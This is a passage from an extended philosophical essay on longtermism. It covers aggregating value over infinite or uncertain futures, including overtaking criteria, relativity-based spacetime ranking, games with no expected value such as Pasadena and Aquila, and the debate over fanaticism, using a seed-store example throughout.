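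It is difficult to say who is whose counterpart. Michael St Jules, a commenter whom Aldred and Tremlett praised, suggested extending the ordinary idea of identity. We call someone the same person in two possible worlds partly because her memories and character have the same causes in both. Relatives also share causes of their character, through the genes of common ancestors, so he proposed pairing people with their closest relatives in the other world. A couple's first child under one option would be the counterpart of their first child under the other, even if the two were conceived on different days.

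After several generations the couples will differ too, and the pairing becomes looser. The two populations may also differ in size, so some people will have no counterpart, and the conflict will return because of them. A second version pairs each future person with the average future person under the other option. Everyone then has a counterpart, but the comparison ignores population size. Ten billion people with an average welfare of 20 would look no better than five billion with the same average, unless the evaluator added a separate rule for population size.

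Impartial Partially rejects counterparts as made up because, on its account, the reasons that matter come from particular people. Yusuf's good fortune doesn't satisfy any claim Xenia has. A donor who pairs them gets the same answer as one who looks only at the valley, because neither asks what the choice means for Xenia herself.

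## Totals over an infinite region

In a finite world, someone who judges outcomes only by adding up their value can count by person, moment or region and get the same total. If the future region is infinite, there may be no total. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinity in ethics* (2001), Peter Vallentyne compares two endless futures, one with two units of value at every time and the other with one. The first seems clearly better, but both totals are infinite, so neither is larger.

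A finite benefit likewise makes no difference to an infinite total. If the future is already infinitely good, its total is infinite whether or not the official builds her seed store. In *Infinite Ethics*, Bostrom (2011) warns that theories that add up value therefore risk paralysis, since they seem to imply that it never matters what we do. If the future also contains infinite suffering, its total is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

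### What physics allows

Two leading cosmological theories make an infinite universe a serious possibility. The flat-lambda model is the dominant account of how the universe expands, and on some versions of it the universe lasts for ever in a state where random fluctuations can still produce life. On the inflationary theory, which is influential but disputed, the universe as a whole may have infinite volume. On either theory, the universe contains infinitely many happy brains and infinitely many miserable ones.

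Tarsney and Wilkinson think the part we can affect is probably still finite, because no influence travels faster than light and life as we know it will end when the universe runs out of usable energy. They describe three ways this could be wrong. Our descendants might create new universes. They might build computers that perform infinitely many steps in a finite time, and so simulate infinitely many minds. Or, long after ordinary life has ended, random fluctuations might occasionally assemble a conscious brain, called a Boltzmann brain. Tarsney and Wilkinson consider the third possibility the closest to established physics, though none of the three is established.

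### Adding up the differences

An evaluator can often avoid infinite totals by adding up only the differences between her options. If $V_a(l)$ and $V_b(l)$ are the values at location $l$ under options $a$ and $b$, she works out

$$\sum_{l} \left(V_a(l) - V_b(l)\right).$$

Option $a$ is better if this sum is positive and does not depend on the order in which she adds the terms. Tarsney and Wilkinson call this principle Sum of Differences, and find that nearly every proposal for comparing infinite worlds agrees with it. For example, two units at every time are better than one unit at every time, because the differences are 1 + 1 + 1 and so on. Even in an infinite universe, the seed store is worth its benefit $B$ minus its cost, and it still doesn't matter in which century the blight occurs.

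For uncertain outcomes, a similar principle compares how likely each level of value is at each location. Building the store would slightly alter the gravity around it, which might change which Boltzmann brains appear after life has ended. But the official has no evidence that building would make any particular brain more likely to appear or to be happy. The probabilities at these locations are the same under both options, so they don't affect the comparison.

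That step relies on the probabilities being equal, as they are in simple cluelessness. If the official's credal set allowed that the store might make happy Boltzmann brains slightly more or slightly less likely, the difference could be infinite in either direction. Tarsney and Wilkinson find it very hard to see how any evidence could favour one option. That supports equal probabilities, but a defender of credal sets might say it supports imprecise ones just as well.

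### Running totals

When two futures differ for ever, the sum of the differences may depend on the order of adding. Economists and philosophers then use the order of time. Let $a_t$ and $b_t$ be the values of two streams in period $t$. The lead of the first stream after $T$ periods is

$$D(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (a_t - b_t).$$

Under the strict *overtaking criterion*, the first stream is better if $D(T)$ is above zero from some time onwards. Under the *catching-up criterion*, the first stream is at least as good if $D(T)$ is never below zero from some time onwards, and it is better if the second stream is not also at least as good as the first. Under either criterion, the streams are equally good if $D(T)$ is exactly zero from some time onwards.

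| First stream | Second stream | Lead of the first stream | Overtaking | Catching-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2, … | 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 1, 2, 3, 4, … | First is better | First is better |
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 0, 1, 0, 1, … | 1, 0, 1, 0, … | No ranking | First is better |
| 0, 5, 0, 0, 0, … | 0, 0, 0, 5, 0, … | 0, 5, 5, 0, 0, … | Equally good | Equally good |

In the second row, the first stream never falls behind, so it passes the catching-up test. The second stream fails that test because it is behind in every odd-numbered period. But the first stream never overtakes the second permanently, because its lead keeps returning to zero.

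The second stream is the first delayed by one period, so the two differ only in timing. If we delay the first stream by two periods instead, giving 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, the original stays ahead by 1 for ever, and both criteria favour it. So when a benefit never ends, its timing can matter even to an evaluator who uses no discount factor. In the third row, by contrast, the lead vanishes once both dates have passed. The official does not need to know when one blight, or any finite number of blights, will come, but she may need to know when a permanent improvement will begin.

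A delay loses only a finite amount of value, so any permanent gain eventually outweighs it. Suppose one policy adds 1 unit per century starting now, while another adds 1.01 units per century but starts 1,000 centuries later. The second policy's total overtakes the first's after 101,000 centuries, or about ten million years, so it ranks higher on both criteria. Anyone who finds that wait too long has to doubt that the future is endless or give some weight to when effects occur.

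Endless time can also leave an evaluator with no best plan, as with Hutter's worker, who keeps putting off her holiday. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which an agent can collect only once and the amount grows by one unit for each period she waits. Settling for a good enough amount does not help if she judges each step separately, because postponing always leaves at least that much available. Vallentyne proposes judging whole strategies instead. The agent can then reject the strategy of never collecting, which yields nothing, and pick any strategy that yields enough.

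### What reordering can change

A plain sum over a finite region does not depend on the order of its terms. No satisfactory rule for endless streams can keep this feature completely. Vallentyne compares these two:

$$1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, \dots \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, \dots$$

The first stream has an extra unit in the second period and is otherwise identical to the other, so it seems better. But each stream contains infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, so we can turn either stream into the other by rearranging its values. If rearranging values never mattered, the two streams would be equally good.

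We therefore have to give up one of two principles. The *Pareto principle* is that an outcome is better if it is better at some locations and worse at none. The other is that rearranging values among locations never changes how good an outcome is. Most writers keep the Pareto principle and allow rearrangements to matter when they move infinitely many values. They still hold that finite rearrangements make no difference, which is all the impartiality we need for the seed store case.

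Even with this weaker impartiality, some gaps like the one in the overtaking criterion are unavoidable. Tarsney and Wilkinson report a result by the economists William Zame and Luc Lauwers, which shows that nobody can explicitly describe a complete ranking of infinite outcomes that respects both the Pareto principle and finite rearrangements.

### Expanding regions of spacetime

Running totals by date are not enough if space is infinite, because a single century may already contain infinitely many people. In the method Wilkinson adapted from Vallentyne and Kagan, the evaluator therefore adds up value outwards from a starting point in both space and time. If $d(x,p)$ is the distance between points $x$ and $p$, the first world is better if, for every starting point $p$,

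$$\sum_{x:\, d(x,p) \le r} \left(V_a(x) - V_b(x)\right) > 0$$

for every radius $r$ beyond some size. To combine space and time into one distance, she can treat a second as equal to the distance light travels in a second.

Wilkinson illustrates this with two worlds, each laid out on a grid of places and times. In one world, a happy life occurs at every place at every time from 1 onwards. In the other, a happy life occurs at every place at time 0, and nothing of value happens afterwards. Both totals are infinite. But if we count the lives within some radius of a grid point at time 0, the first world soon has more as the radius grows.

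| Radius | Lives in the recurring world | Lives in the one-time world |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 11 | 7 |
| 10 | 148 | 21 |

The first world stays ahead as the circle grows, and we would get the same result from any other starting point. Moving a single life to another place and time would not change the result either, because a large enough circle would contain both positions.

### Observers who disagree about distance

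This method works only if there is a fact about how far apart two events are in space and in time. According to relativity, observers moving at different speeds measure different distances and durations and disagree about which events are simultaneous, and none of them is more correct than the others.

Wilkinson shows why this matters with a planet called Erid, whose civilisation will last for ever. Its people are born at regular intervals and live equally happy lives. A traveller can either pass by or visit, which would slightly disturb the planet's motion without affecting anyone's welfare. Intuitively, the two outcomes are equally good.

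But if Erid drifts away, each birth occurs slightly further from the starting point, so it enters the expanding circle later. Suppose there is one birth a year and Erid drifts at a tenth of the speed of light. Ignoring relativity's effect on clocks, the count for the drifting planet is one birth behind after about 200 years and never catches up, so the method ranks the visit as worse. Yet the people on the drifting planet could equally well regard themselves as at rest, and by their measurements the visit would be better.

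Relativity also makes moving clocks run slow. If the visit set Erid moving at four-fifths of the speed of light, a century on the undisturbed planet's calendar would contain 100 births there but only 60 on the moving planet. A century on the moving planet's calendar would contain 100 births there and 60 on the undisturbed planet. Running totals by date have the same problem, since which outcome is ahead depends on the calendar used.

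One response is to let the ranking depend on the speed of the person who makes it. The traveller could then make an outcome better by speeding up, which Wilkinson finds absurd. Another response is to rank outcomes only when observers at every speed agree, but then the traveller cannot compare even two outcomes as similar as these.

He also considers the philosopher Cian Dorr's proposal to choose an earlier and a later event and add up the value at every point that could receive a signal from the first and send one to the second. All observers agree on which points these are. But to expand the region, we need a series of such pairs of events, and observers moving at different speeds would naturally choose different ones.

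### A distance on which all observers agree

There is one measure of separation that does not depend on the observer's speed. For events that are $\Delta x$ apart in space and $\Delta t$ apart in time, it is

$$s^2 = \Delta x^2 - \Delta t^2.$$

The third birth on undisturbed Erid occurs at time 3 and distance 0, so $s^2$ is −9. If Erid moves at four-fifths of the speed of light, its third birth occurs at time 5 and distance 4 on the same calendar, so $s^2$ is 16 − 25, which is also −9. If we expand the region in order of the absolute value of $s^2$, the two births enter it together and cancel. Every other pair also cancels, so the outcomes count as equally good.

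These regions have infinite volume. Light leaving the starting point travels a distance $t$ in time $t$, so $s^2$ is zero along its whole path, and even the smallest region includes all of that path. Infinitely many valuable events could lie along it, so the evaluator may get an infinite or undefined sum at the first step.

Wilkinson's solution is to start from a point in the agent's past. Suppose the starting point is at the agent's location, one year before she chooses. Light that leaves her when she chooses has covered a distance of $t-1$ by time $t$, so the size of $s^2$ along its path is

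$$t^2 - (t-1)^2 = 2t - 1.$$

This grows with time, so a region that extends to a size of 9 includes the light's path only until year 5. The whole region is infinite, but only a finite part of it lies in the agent's future, the only place where her options differ. Under the resulting rule, one outcome is better than another if at least one starting point gives it a finite lead that stays positive and no starting point gives the other such a lead.

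This solves the problem of Erid, but in its simplest form the method can rank one outcome above a second and the second above a third without ranking the first above the third. Wilkinson has a more complicated version that avoids this. Because gravity curves spacetime, he also has to replace $s$ with a measure that depends on where matter is. He shows how this works around a single massive body and expects it to work in most realistic cases, but suspects that it fails in exotic spacetimes where a path can loop back into its own past.

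The method also depends on a causal view of choice. Some decision theorists think an agent should consider what her choice reveals about similar agents elsewhere, including those she cannot affect. An infinite universe may contain infinitely many such agents, and her options may then differ over an infinite part of a region.

### Unknown dates in an endless future

An evaluator needs more than a ranking of infinite worlds to choose under uncertainty. To calculate an expected value, she needs a number for each world, and Wilkinson (2020) notes in *Infinite aggregation and risk* that few methods supply one. The main alternative is to calculate the expected value at each location and compare those values.

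Judging outcomes by their total over an infinite region can go wrong when the timing of effects is unknown. Suppose a project will help one century and harm the next, but nobody knows which century it will help.

| Century it helps | Probability | Gain in that century | Loss in the next | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 13 | 14 | −1 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 29 | 30 | −1 |
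| n | $1/2^n$ | $2^{n+1} - 3$ | $2^{n+1} - 2$ | −1 |

The first century has an expected gain of 1/2. The second has an expected gain of 5/4 from the second row and an expected loss of 1 from the first, for a net expected gain of 1/4. The third has a net expected gain of 1/8, and so on. Every century therefore has a net expected gain, and these gains add up to 1. But whichever century the project helps, it lowers the total by 1.

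The conflict depends on the list of possible dates being endless. If the list ended, the century after the last date would have an expected loss large enough to restore agreement. Tarsney and Wilkinson describe the general conflict between statewise dominance and preferring whatever raises the expected value at every location. Statewise dominance seems safer, since the official knows she will regret the project whatever happens. However, the example requires possible gains that grow without limit.

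### People against places

In an infinite world, counting by region instead of by person can change the ranking even for an evaluator who never brackets. Suppose each of Vallentyne's two streams describes an endless row of houses with one person in each, and the same people live in both worlds with the same welfare but in different houses. An evaluator who counts by house finds the first row better, because one house has more welfare in it and none has less, while one who counts by person finds the rows equally good because everyone's welfare is the same in both.

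Counting by person seems closer to what matters, but the philosopher Amanda Askell has shown that the Pareto principle for persons, combined with impartiality, leaves a great many outcomes incomparable. A simplified version of the argument starts with people living in an endless row of numbered houses. Option 1 helps everyone in the odd-numbered houses, and option 2 helps everyone in the even-numbered ones. Each person helped benefits by the same amount.

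Two more options affect the same people. Option 3 helps everyone option 2 helps, and also an infinite half of the people option 1 helps. Option 4 helps only the other half of that group, which is also infinite. Option 3 is better than option 2 because it helps more people and leaves no one worse off, and option 1 is better than option 4 for the same reason.

Suppose also that people live in different houses under options 3 and 4, so that option 3 helps the odd-numbered houses and option 4 the even-numbered ones. The new pair then looks exactly like the original pair, apart from which people live where. An impartial evaluator must rank the two pairs in the same way. If option 2 is at least as good as option 1, option 4 is at least as good as option 3, and therefore

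$$2 \succeq 1 \succ 4 \succeq 3 \succ 2,$$

where $\succeq$ means "at least as good as" and $\succ$ means "better than". Option 2 would be better than itself. A similar argument shows that option 1 cannot be at least as good as option 2, so the two are incomparable.

The argument requires only that both groups be infinite, so it also applies when option 1 helps 99 of every 100 people and option 2 helps the remaining one. Askell accepts that the options are incomparable and continues to count by person. Wilkinson counts by position in spacetime, which lets him say that helping the 99 is better. His verdict is much easier to believe, but it requires him to accept that moving people around can make a world better even when it benefits none of them.

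### Longtermism in an infinite world

Tarsney and Wilkinson reach cautiously favourable conclusions about the case for longtermism. If our choices change the prospects of only finitely many locations, we can ignore the rest of the universe and use the ordinary argument for longtermism. If we can change the prospects of infinitely many locations, and can still compare our options, the case becomes stronger, because an infinite improvement outweighs any finite one and would almost certainly lie in the far future.

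*Eternal futures and finite agency* objects to the idea that there is a part of the universe we can affect. It argues that if the future exists just as the present does, longtermists cannot explain how anyone could change it. But an official can affect the future without changing it from one state to another. If she builds a store for food, she affects the future as long as fewer people will starve than would have starved without it.

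Incomparability is a more serious threat. Suppose a policy raises the chance that an endless population will exist from 50% to 51%, and that its members' lives are worth 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on. Tarsney and Wilkinson find it intuitively unclear whether this is an improvement. The catching-up criterion makes the answer depend on who is born first, which is hard to believe. It counts the policy as an improvement because the running total alternates between 1 and 0, but if a miserable life came first, the total would alternate between −1 and 0 and the same policy would count as making things worse.

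In another of their cases, a policy makes it more likely that the lives of an endless population will be worth 2, 6, 2, 6 and so on, instead of 3, 4, 3, 4 and so on. Under the first pattern, half the people are worse off by 1 unit and half are better off by 2. Running totals favour this pattern, because its lead goes −1, 1, 0, 2, 1, 3 and continues to trend upward. But if the same people were ordered with three losers before each gainer, the lead would trend downward without limit. An evaluator who thinks order should not matter here cannot compare the two patterns.

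Tarsney and Wilkinson say that if such cases are common in practice, we may have good reason to abandon the kind of summing the argument relies on. We could instead discount later value heavily enough to keep the sum finite, count only those who will exist whatever we choose, or ignore very small probabilities. They think each of these alternatives has worse drawbacks than the existing ways of extending the sum to infinite worlds. They hope the right extension, which they admit nobody has found yet, will leave few real choices incomparable.

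The difficulty is greatest for the choices that longtermists care about most. Someone's choice of breakfast probably doesn't affect her estimate of humanity's chances of survival, but an asteroid defence does, so it also affects the chance that our descendants will one day create infinitely many minds. The same is true of a seed store, if the famine it prevents could have ended civilisation.

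## When the expected total is undefined or rests on tiny chances

The expected total can be undefined even if an evaluator is sure that the future will contain only a finite amount of value. This happens when the possible totals have no upper or lower limit and the probabilities of extreme totals fall too slowly.

### Games with no expected value

The philosophers Harris Nover and Alan Hájek invented a simple example, the Pasadena game. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that takes $n$ tosses, the payoff is $2^n/n$, which is a gain when $n$ is odd and a loss when $n$ is even.

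| Tosses needed | Probability | Payoff | Probability × payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −2 | −1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −4 | −1/4 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 32/5 | 1/5 |

The expected value should be the sum of the last column, continued forever. If we add the terms in the order of the table, the total approaches 0.69. But only one of the payoffs will happen, so there is no obvious reason to add the terms in that order, and other orders give different totals.

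| Order of adding | Sum |
|---|---|
| One gain, then one loss | 0.69 |
| Two gains, then one loss | 1.04 |
| One gain, then four losses | 0 |
| One gain, then five losses | −0.11 |

We can get any total we like by changing the order in which we add the terms, because the gains alone add up to infinity and the losses alone to minus infinity. The game therefore has no expected value, although every payoff is finite.

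The Cauchy distribution has the same defect. Its density is

$$p(v) = \frac{1}{\pi(1+v^2)},$$

a symmetric hump centred on zero. Half the probability lies between −1 and 1, but the tails are thick, and the chance of a value further than 100 from zero is still about 0.6%. Zero looks like the obvious average. If we add up the contributions between $-M$ and $M$ and let $M$ grow, we do get zero, but if we add them up between $-M$ and $2M$ we get 0.22.

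Expected value theory cannot compare a game that has no expected value, such as the Pasadena game, with a sure payoff, with another game, or even with an identical copy of itself. An option with even a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to the Pasadena game also has no expected value, whatever its other possible outcomes.

### Why the future may be like this

In *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (2026), Wilkinson argues that every real option has an undefined expected total. One quick argument is that somebody might play the Pasadena game some day. He does not rely on this argument, since we may know that nobody ever will play it.

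His main argument starts from a time so remote that our evidence about it consists only of long-running physical trends. By then, life may have spread into separate clusters, which the expansion of the universe eventually carries too far apart to affect one another. No local disaster can then kill everyone. Each cluster may die out or found another, and Wilkinson assumes that it is at least as likely to found one. The total value is proportional to the years that all the clusters last between them, with an even chance that an average year is good or bad. He replaces the resulting distribution with a simpler one, which he calls the Aquila game:

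$$p(v) = \frac{a}{b + |v|\sqrt{|v|}}.$$

Its tails are even thicker than those of the Cauchy distribution. A total a hundred times larger is only about ten times less likely.

The assumption about founding and dying needs more care than Wilkinson gives it. If clusters found new ones faster than they die, there is some chance that the process never ends, and the total is then infinite. If they die faster, the expected number of cluster-years is finite and equals one divided by the difference between the two yearly rates. The total is certain to be finite but has no expected value only if the two rates are exactly equal, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

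But the argument works again if the evaluator doesn't know the rates. Suppose she is sure that clusters die faster than they establish new ones, and thinks the gap is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 in 1,000 a year. Gaps above one in a million contribute about 6,900 cluster-years to the expected number. Including gaps down to one in a billion raises this to 13,800, and down to one in a trillion, to 20,700. The expected number grows without limit as smaller gaps are included, for much the same reason that the sum of the weights does under an unknown discount rate. If the years may be good or bad, the expected gain and the expected loss are both infinite.

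Wilkinson considers three objections to his model: endless growth may be physically impossible, some disasters might strike every cluster at once, and future lives are probably more likely to be good than bad. He replies that we don't know whether the first two are true, so the model keeps some probability, and any probability above zero is enough to make the expected total undefined. He accepts the third and makes one tail thicker than the other, but the expected total is still undefined as long as both tails are thick.

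To avoid this conclusion, an evaluator has to give the model, and everything like it, a probability of exactly zero, which seems overconfident. But if she gives any of them a nonzero probability and relies only on expected value theory, she can't say that saving a child is better than doing nothing, or that two breakfast cereals with identical prospects are equally good. This consequence is so drastic that it casts as much doubt on the theory as on anyone's view of the future.

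### Repairing the expected total

Wilkinson tests each repair on five kinds of choice. In the first, the options have the same prospects, as with the cereals. In the second, one option adds a sure benefit now, such as saving a life. In the third, one option raises the chance of a good future relative to a bad one, if humanity survives. In the fourth, one option raises the chance that humanity survives. In the fifth, one option does several of these things at once, as most real projects would.

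One repair is to be sensitive to risk. The evaluator gives each total a utility that rises more and more slowly for gains and falls more and more slowly for losses, and takes the expected utility. Wilkinson illustrates this with the square root, but that grows too fast for his own game. The Aquila density falls roughly as $1/v^{1.5}$, so multiplying it by $\sqrt{v}$ leaves $1/v$, and those contributions still add up without limit. A cube root grows slowly enough to keep them finite. He grants that risk sensitivity can handle all five cases, but asks whether someone who finds risk neutrality convincing must give it up.

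Another repair, which also helps with infinite totals, is to compare options by their differences. The evaluator matches the worst outcome of one option with the worst of the other, the median with the median, and so on, then averages the gaps. If two options differ only in that one saves a life worth $s$, every gap is $s$, so that option is better by $s$. Wilkinson rejects this method because it cannot compare options that differ in the chance of survival. Comparing those options means comparing an Aquila game with a sure total of zero, and the average gap is then undefined, like the game's expected value.

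The philosopher Kenny Easwaran proposed valuing a game at the number its average payoff would settle on over repeated plays. This gives the Pasadena game a value but not the Aquila game, because the Aquila game's average over many plays is at least as spread out as a single play. The proposal therefore fails in all five cases.

Wilkinson's own proposal trims the distribution. Let $v_O(P)$ be the value that lies a fraction $P$ of the way along the possible totals of option $O$, from worst to best. The evaluator removes an equal slice of probability $\varepsilon$ from each end, works out the contribution of the rest, and lets the slices shrink:

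$$IV(O) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \int_{\varepsilon}^{1-\varepsilon} v_O(P)\, dP.$$

He calls the result the invariant value, and it equals the expected value whenever the expected value exists. It is 0 for the Cauchy distribution and the symmetric Aquila game, and 0.69 for the Pasadena game. He covers all five cases by applying the same trimming to the matched differences between two options.

Wilkinson defends equal slices on the grounds that only they value every symmetric distribution at its centre, which is a fair reason. A more serious problem is that the theory violates independence, the principle that mixing two options with the same third option never changes their ranking. Under the theory, a symmetric Aquila game and a sure total of zero are equally good. But if each has a 50% chance of being replaced by the same future, whose good tail is thicker than its bad one, the mixture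 containing the Aquila game is better by an unlimited margin. Wilkinson cites proofs that no theory can keep independence here without giving up something else very plausible.

When the good tail is thicker, the trimmed total grows without limit as the slices shrink, so the theory also implies that any increase in the chance of such a future, however slight, outweighs any finite benefit to people alive now. This makes the problem worse for an evaluator who is clueless about the sign. If bed nets make such a future slightly more likely on some distributions in her credal set and slightly less likely on others, no number of children saved can settle the comparison.

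### The case for letting tiny chances decide

Tiny chances can determine how options compare even when every expected total exists, as Tarsney's calculations about settling the stars showed. *Fanaticism* is the view that any guaranteed benefit, however large, is worse than any chance, however small, of winning a large enough finite prize. Expected value theory implies fanaticism if totals have no upper limit.

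Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* starts with a donor who has 2,000 dollars. She can prevent one death from malaria, or pay for research that might, in the very remote future, let blissful minds run forever on an exotic form of matter. Even if the research has only a one in $10^{100}$ chance of success, expected value theory favours it. Wilkinson shares the intuition that this verdict is absurd, but argues that people are bad at thinking about small probabilities and that every way of avoiding it is worse.

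*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) gives the simplest argument. A dying man holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then to swap that for one that gives a hundred years with probability $0.999^2$, and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and makes it only 0.1% less likely, so each looks like an improvement. But after 50,000 trades, the man has less than one chance in $10^{21}$ of living past the night. He must make every trade (which the paper calls reckless), refuse some trade however large its prize (timid), or deny that "better than" is transitive.

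Wilkinson admits that refusing a trade may seem a minor drawback, so he adds a dilemma. Suppose a donor prefers saving one life for certain to a one-in-a-million chance of any prize, however large. If she would accept such a chance in place of some much smaller certain benefit, then multiplying all the values by the same amount would reverse her preference, although the structure of the choice is unchanged. If she would not, then somewhere between one in a million and certainty there are two almost equal probabilities such that any benefit, however small, at the higher probability is at least as good as any prize, however large, at the lower one.

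His last argument uses the same thick tails that left the expected total undefined. Suppose a historian would rather have 1 unit of value for certain than a 1% chance of any prize, however large. She is also unsure how much value the ancient Indus Valley civilisation contained, and her uncertainty follows a Cauchy distribution with half its probability within 100 units of the centre. If the prize is large enough, adding this unknown amount to both options gives the gamble a better chance of reaching any given total, so she must prefer the gamble. Yet she knows that if she studied the civilisation and learned the true amount, she would go back to preferring the sure unit, whatever that amount was.

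This is a strange position, but people who accept fanaticism end up in a similar one. Beckstead and Thomas consider the St Petersburg game, which pays $2^n$ with probability $1/2^n$ and so has an infinite expected value. Suppose a fanatic holds a ticket for one such game and is offered a ticket for another in exchange. Whatever finite amount her own game paid, she would then prefer the unplayed game. She knows she will want to swap after seeing the result, but she has no reason to swap now. Fanatics must also prefer any chance of an infinite benefit to any certain finite benefit, so their decisions depend on possibilities like those in the previous section.

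In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney argues that always refusing such gambles conflicts with three plausible principles: that preferences do not run in a circle, that a minimal form of dominance holds, and that any outcome could be better or worse. But the positive argument for fanaticism needs more contentious premises. He suggests that people who dislike fanaticism should allow themselves incomplete preferences, which neither require nor forbid the gamble. This is probably the easiest view to defend, but it doesn't tell a donor whether to take such gambles.

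### Bounds, risk aversion and thresholds

Timid views come in three main forms. One puts a limit on how good or bad a total can be, so that beyond some point further lives add almost nothing. The expected total is then always defined, because a bounded quantity always has an average. The main drawback is that the importance of helping people here depends on what happened elsewhere. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out that the past was secretly terrible. If the past was good, the world is already near the limit, and a benefit to everyone alive hardly counts. The citizens may then have to prefer an act that helps only a few people, and only if an unlikely conspiracy theory about the past is true. A limit on how bad a total can be is even harder to believe, because a further billion years of misery would barely matter in a world that had already contained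 enough misery.

Ordinary risk aversion isn't enough to avoid fanaticism. With a square-root utility, a one-in-a-million chance still beats a sure benefit if the prize is more than a trillion times larger. Utility has to have a limit, and few people would accept what follows from that. In one of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, a coin toss brings a long happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. If $10^{10}$ happy years is close enough to the limit, a person should refuse to raise the prize to $10^{80}$ years if doing so adds one more second of misery on tails.

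The third form ignores very small probabilities. Taken literally, its results depend on how finely someone describes the outcomes, since a 50% chance of ten happy years can also be described as a vast number of slightly different possible lives, each too unlikely to count. Beckstead and Thomas therefore consider a version that disregards the most extreme outcomes at each end of the distribution, up to a fixed probability, except to break ties. This version also gives the Aquila game a value, much as Wilkinson's trimming does before the trimmed portions are shrunk to zero. But it implies that saving $10^{80}$ lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than saving one life with a probability just above it.

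Schwitzgebel draws a different lesson from the devil's tickets. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), he says that formal decision theory fails when values are huge, and that we can then set it aside without being irrational. People managed without it for most of history, but they were not trying to add up the value of everything that will ever happen. Someone who is trying to do that needs another method to replace it.

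### When the date matters again

Under these views, the unknown date of an effect doesn't matter if the evaluator limits only the overall total, just as it doesn't matter in a plain sum, but it does matter if she limits each century's total separately.

Suppose two later centuries will contain 95 and 50 units of value without a seed store. The store would add 10 units in whichever century the blight comes, but nobody knows which century that will be.

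| Rule | Credit if the blight comes in the richer century | Credit if it comes in the poorer century |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 10 | 10 |
| The total cannot exceed 150 | 5 | 5 |
| No century can exceed 100 | 5 | 10 |

With a limit on the total, the official can credit the store with 5 units and ignore the date. She still needs to know how much value there is elsewhere, since the store would count for its full 10 if the two centuries held 100 units between them instead of 145. If the limit applies to each century instead, she also needs to know the date. Separate limits also don't protect her from fanaticism, because a future with enough centuries can still have an arbitrarily large total.

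The effect of a probability threshold can also depend on how time is divided. Suppose the blight is certain to come once in the next million years, is equally likely in any of them, and the official ignores chances below one in 100,000. If she applies this rule to each year, every chance is one in a million, so she ignores them all and counts no benefit from the store. If she applies it to each century, every chance is one in 10,000, so she counts them all. If she applies it to the total, she ignores nothing, because the store is certain to add its 10 units.
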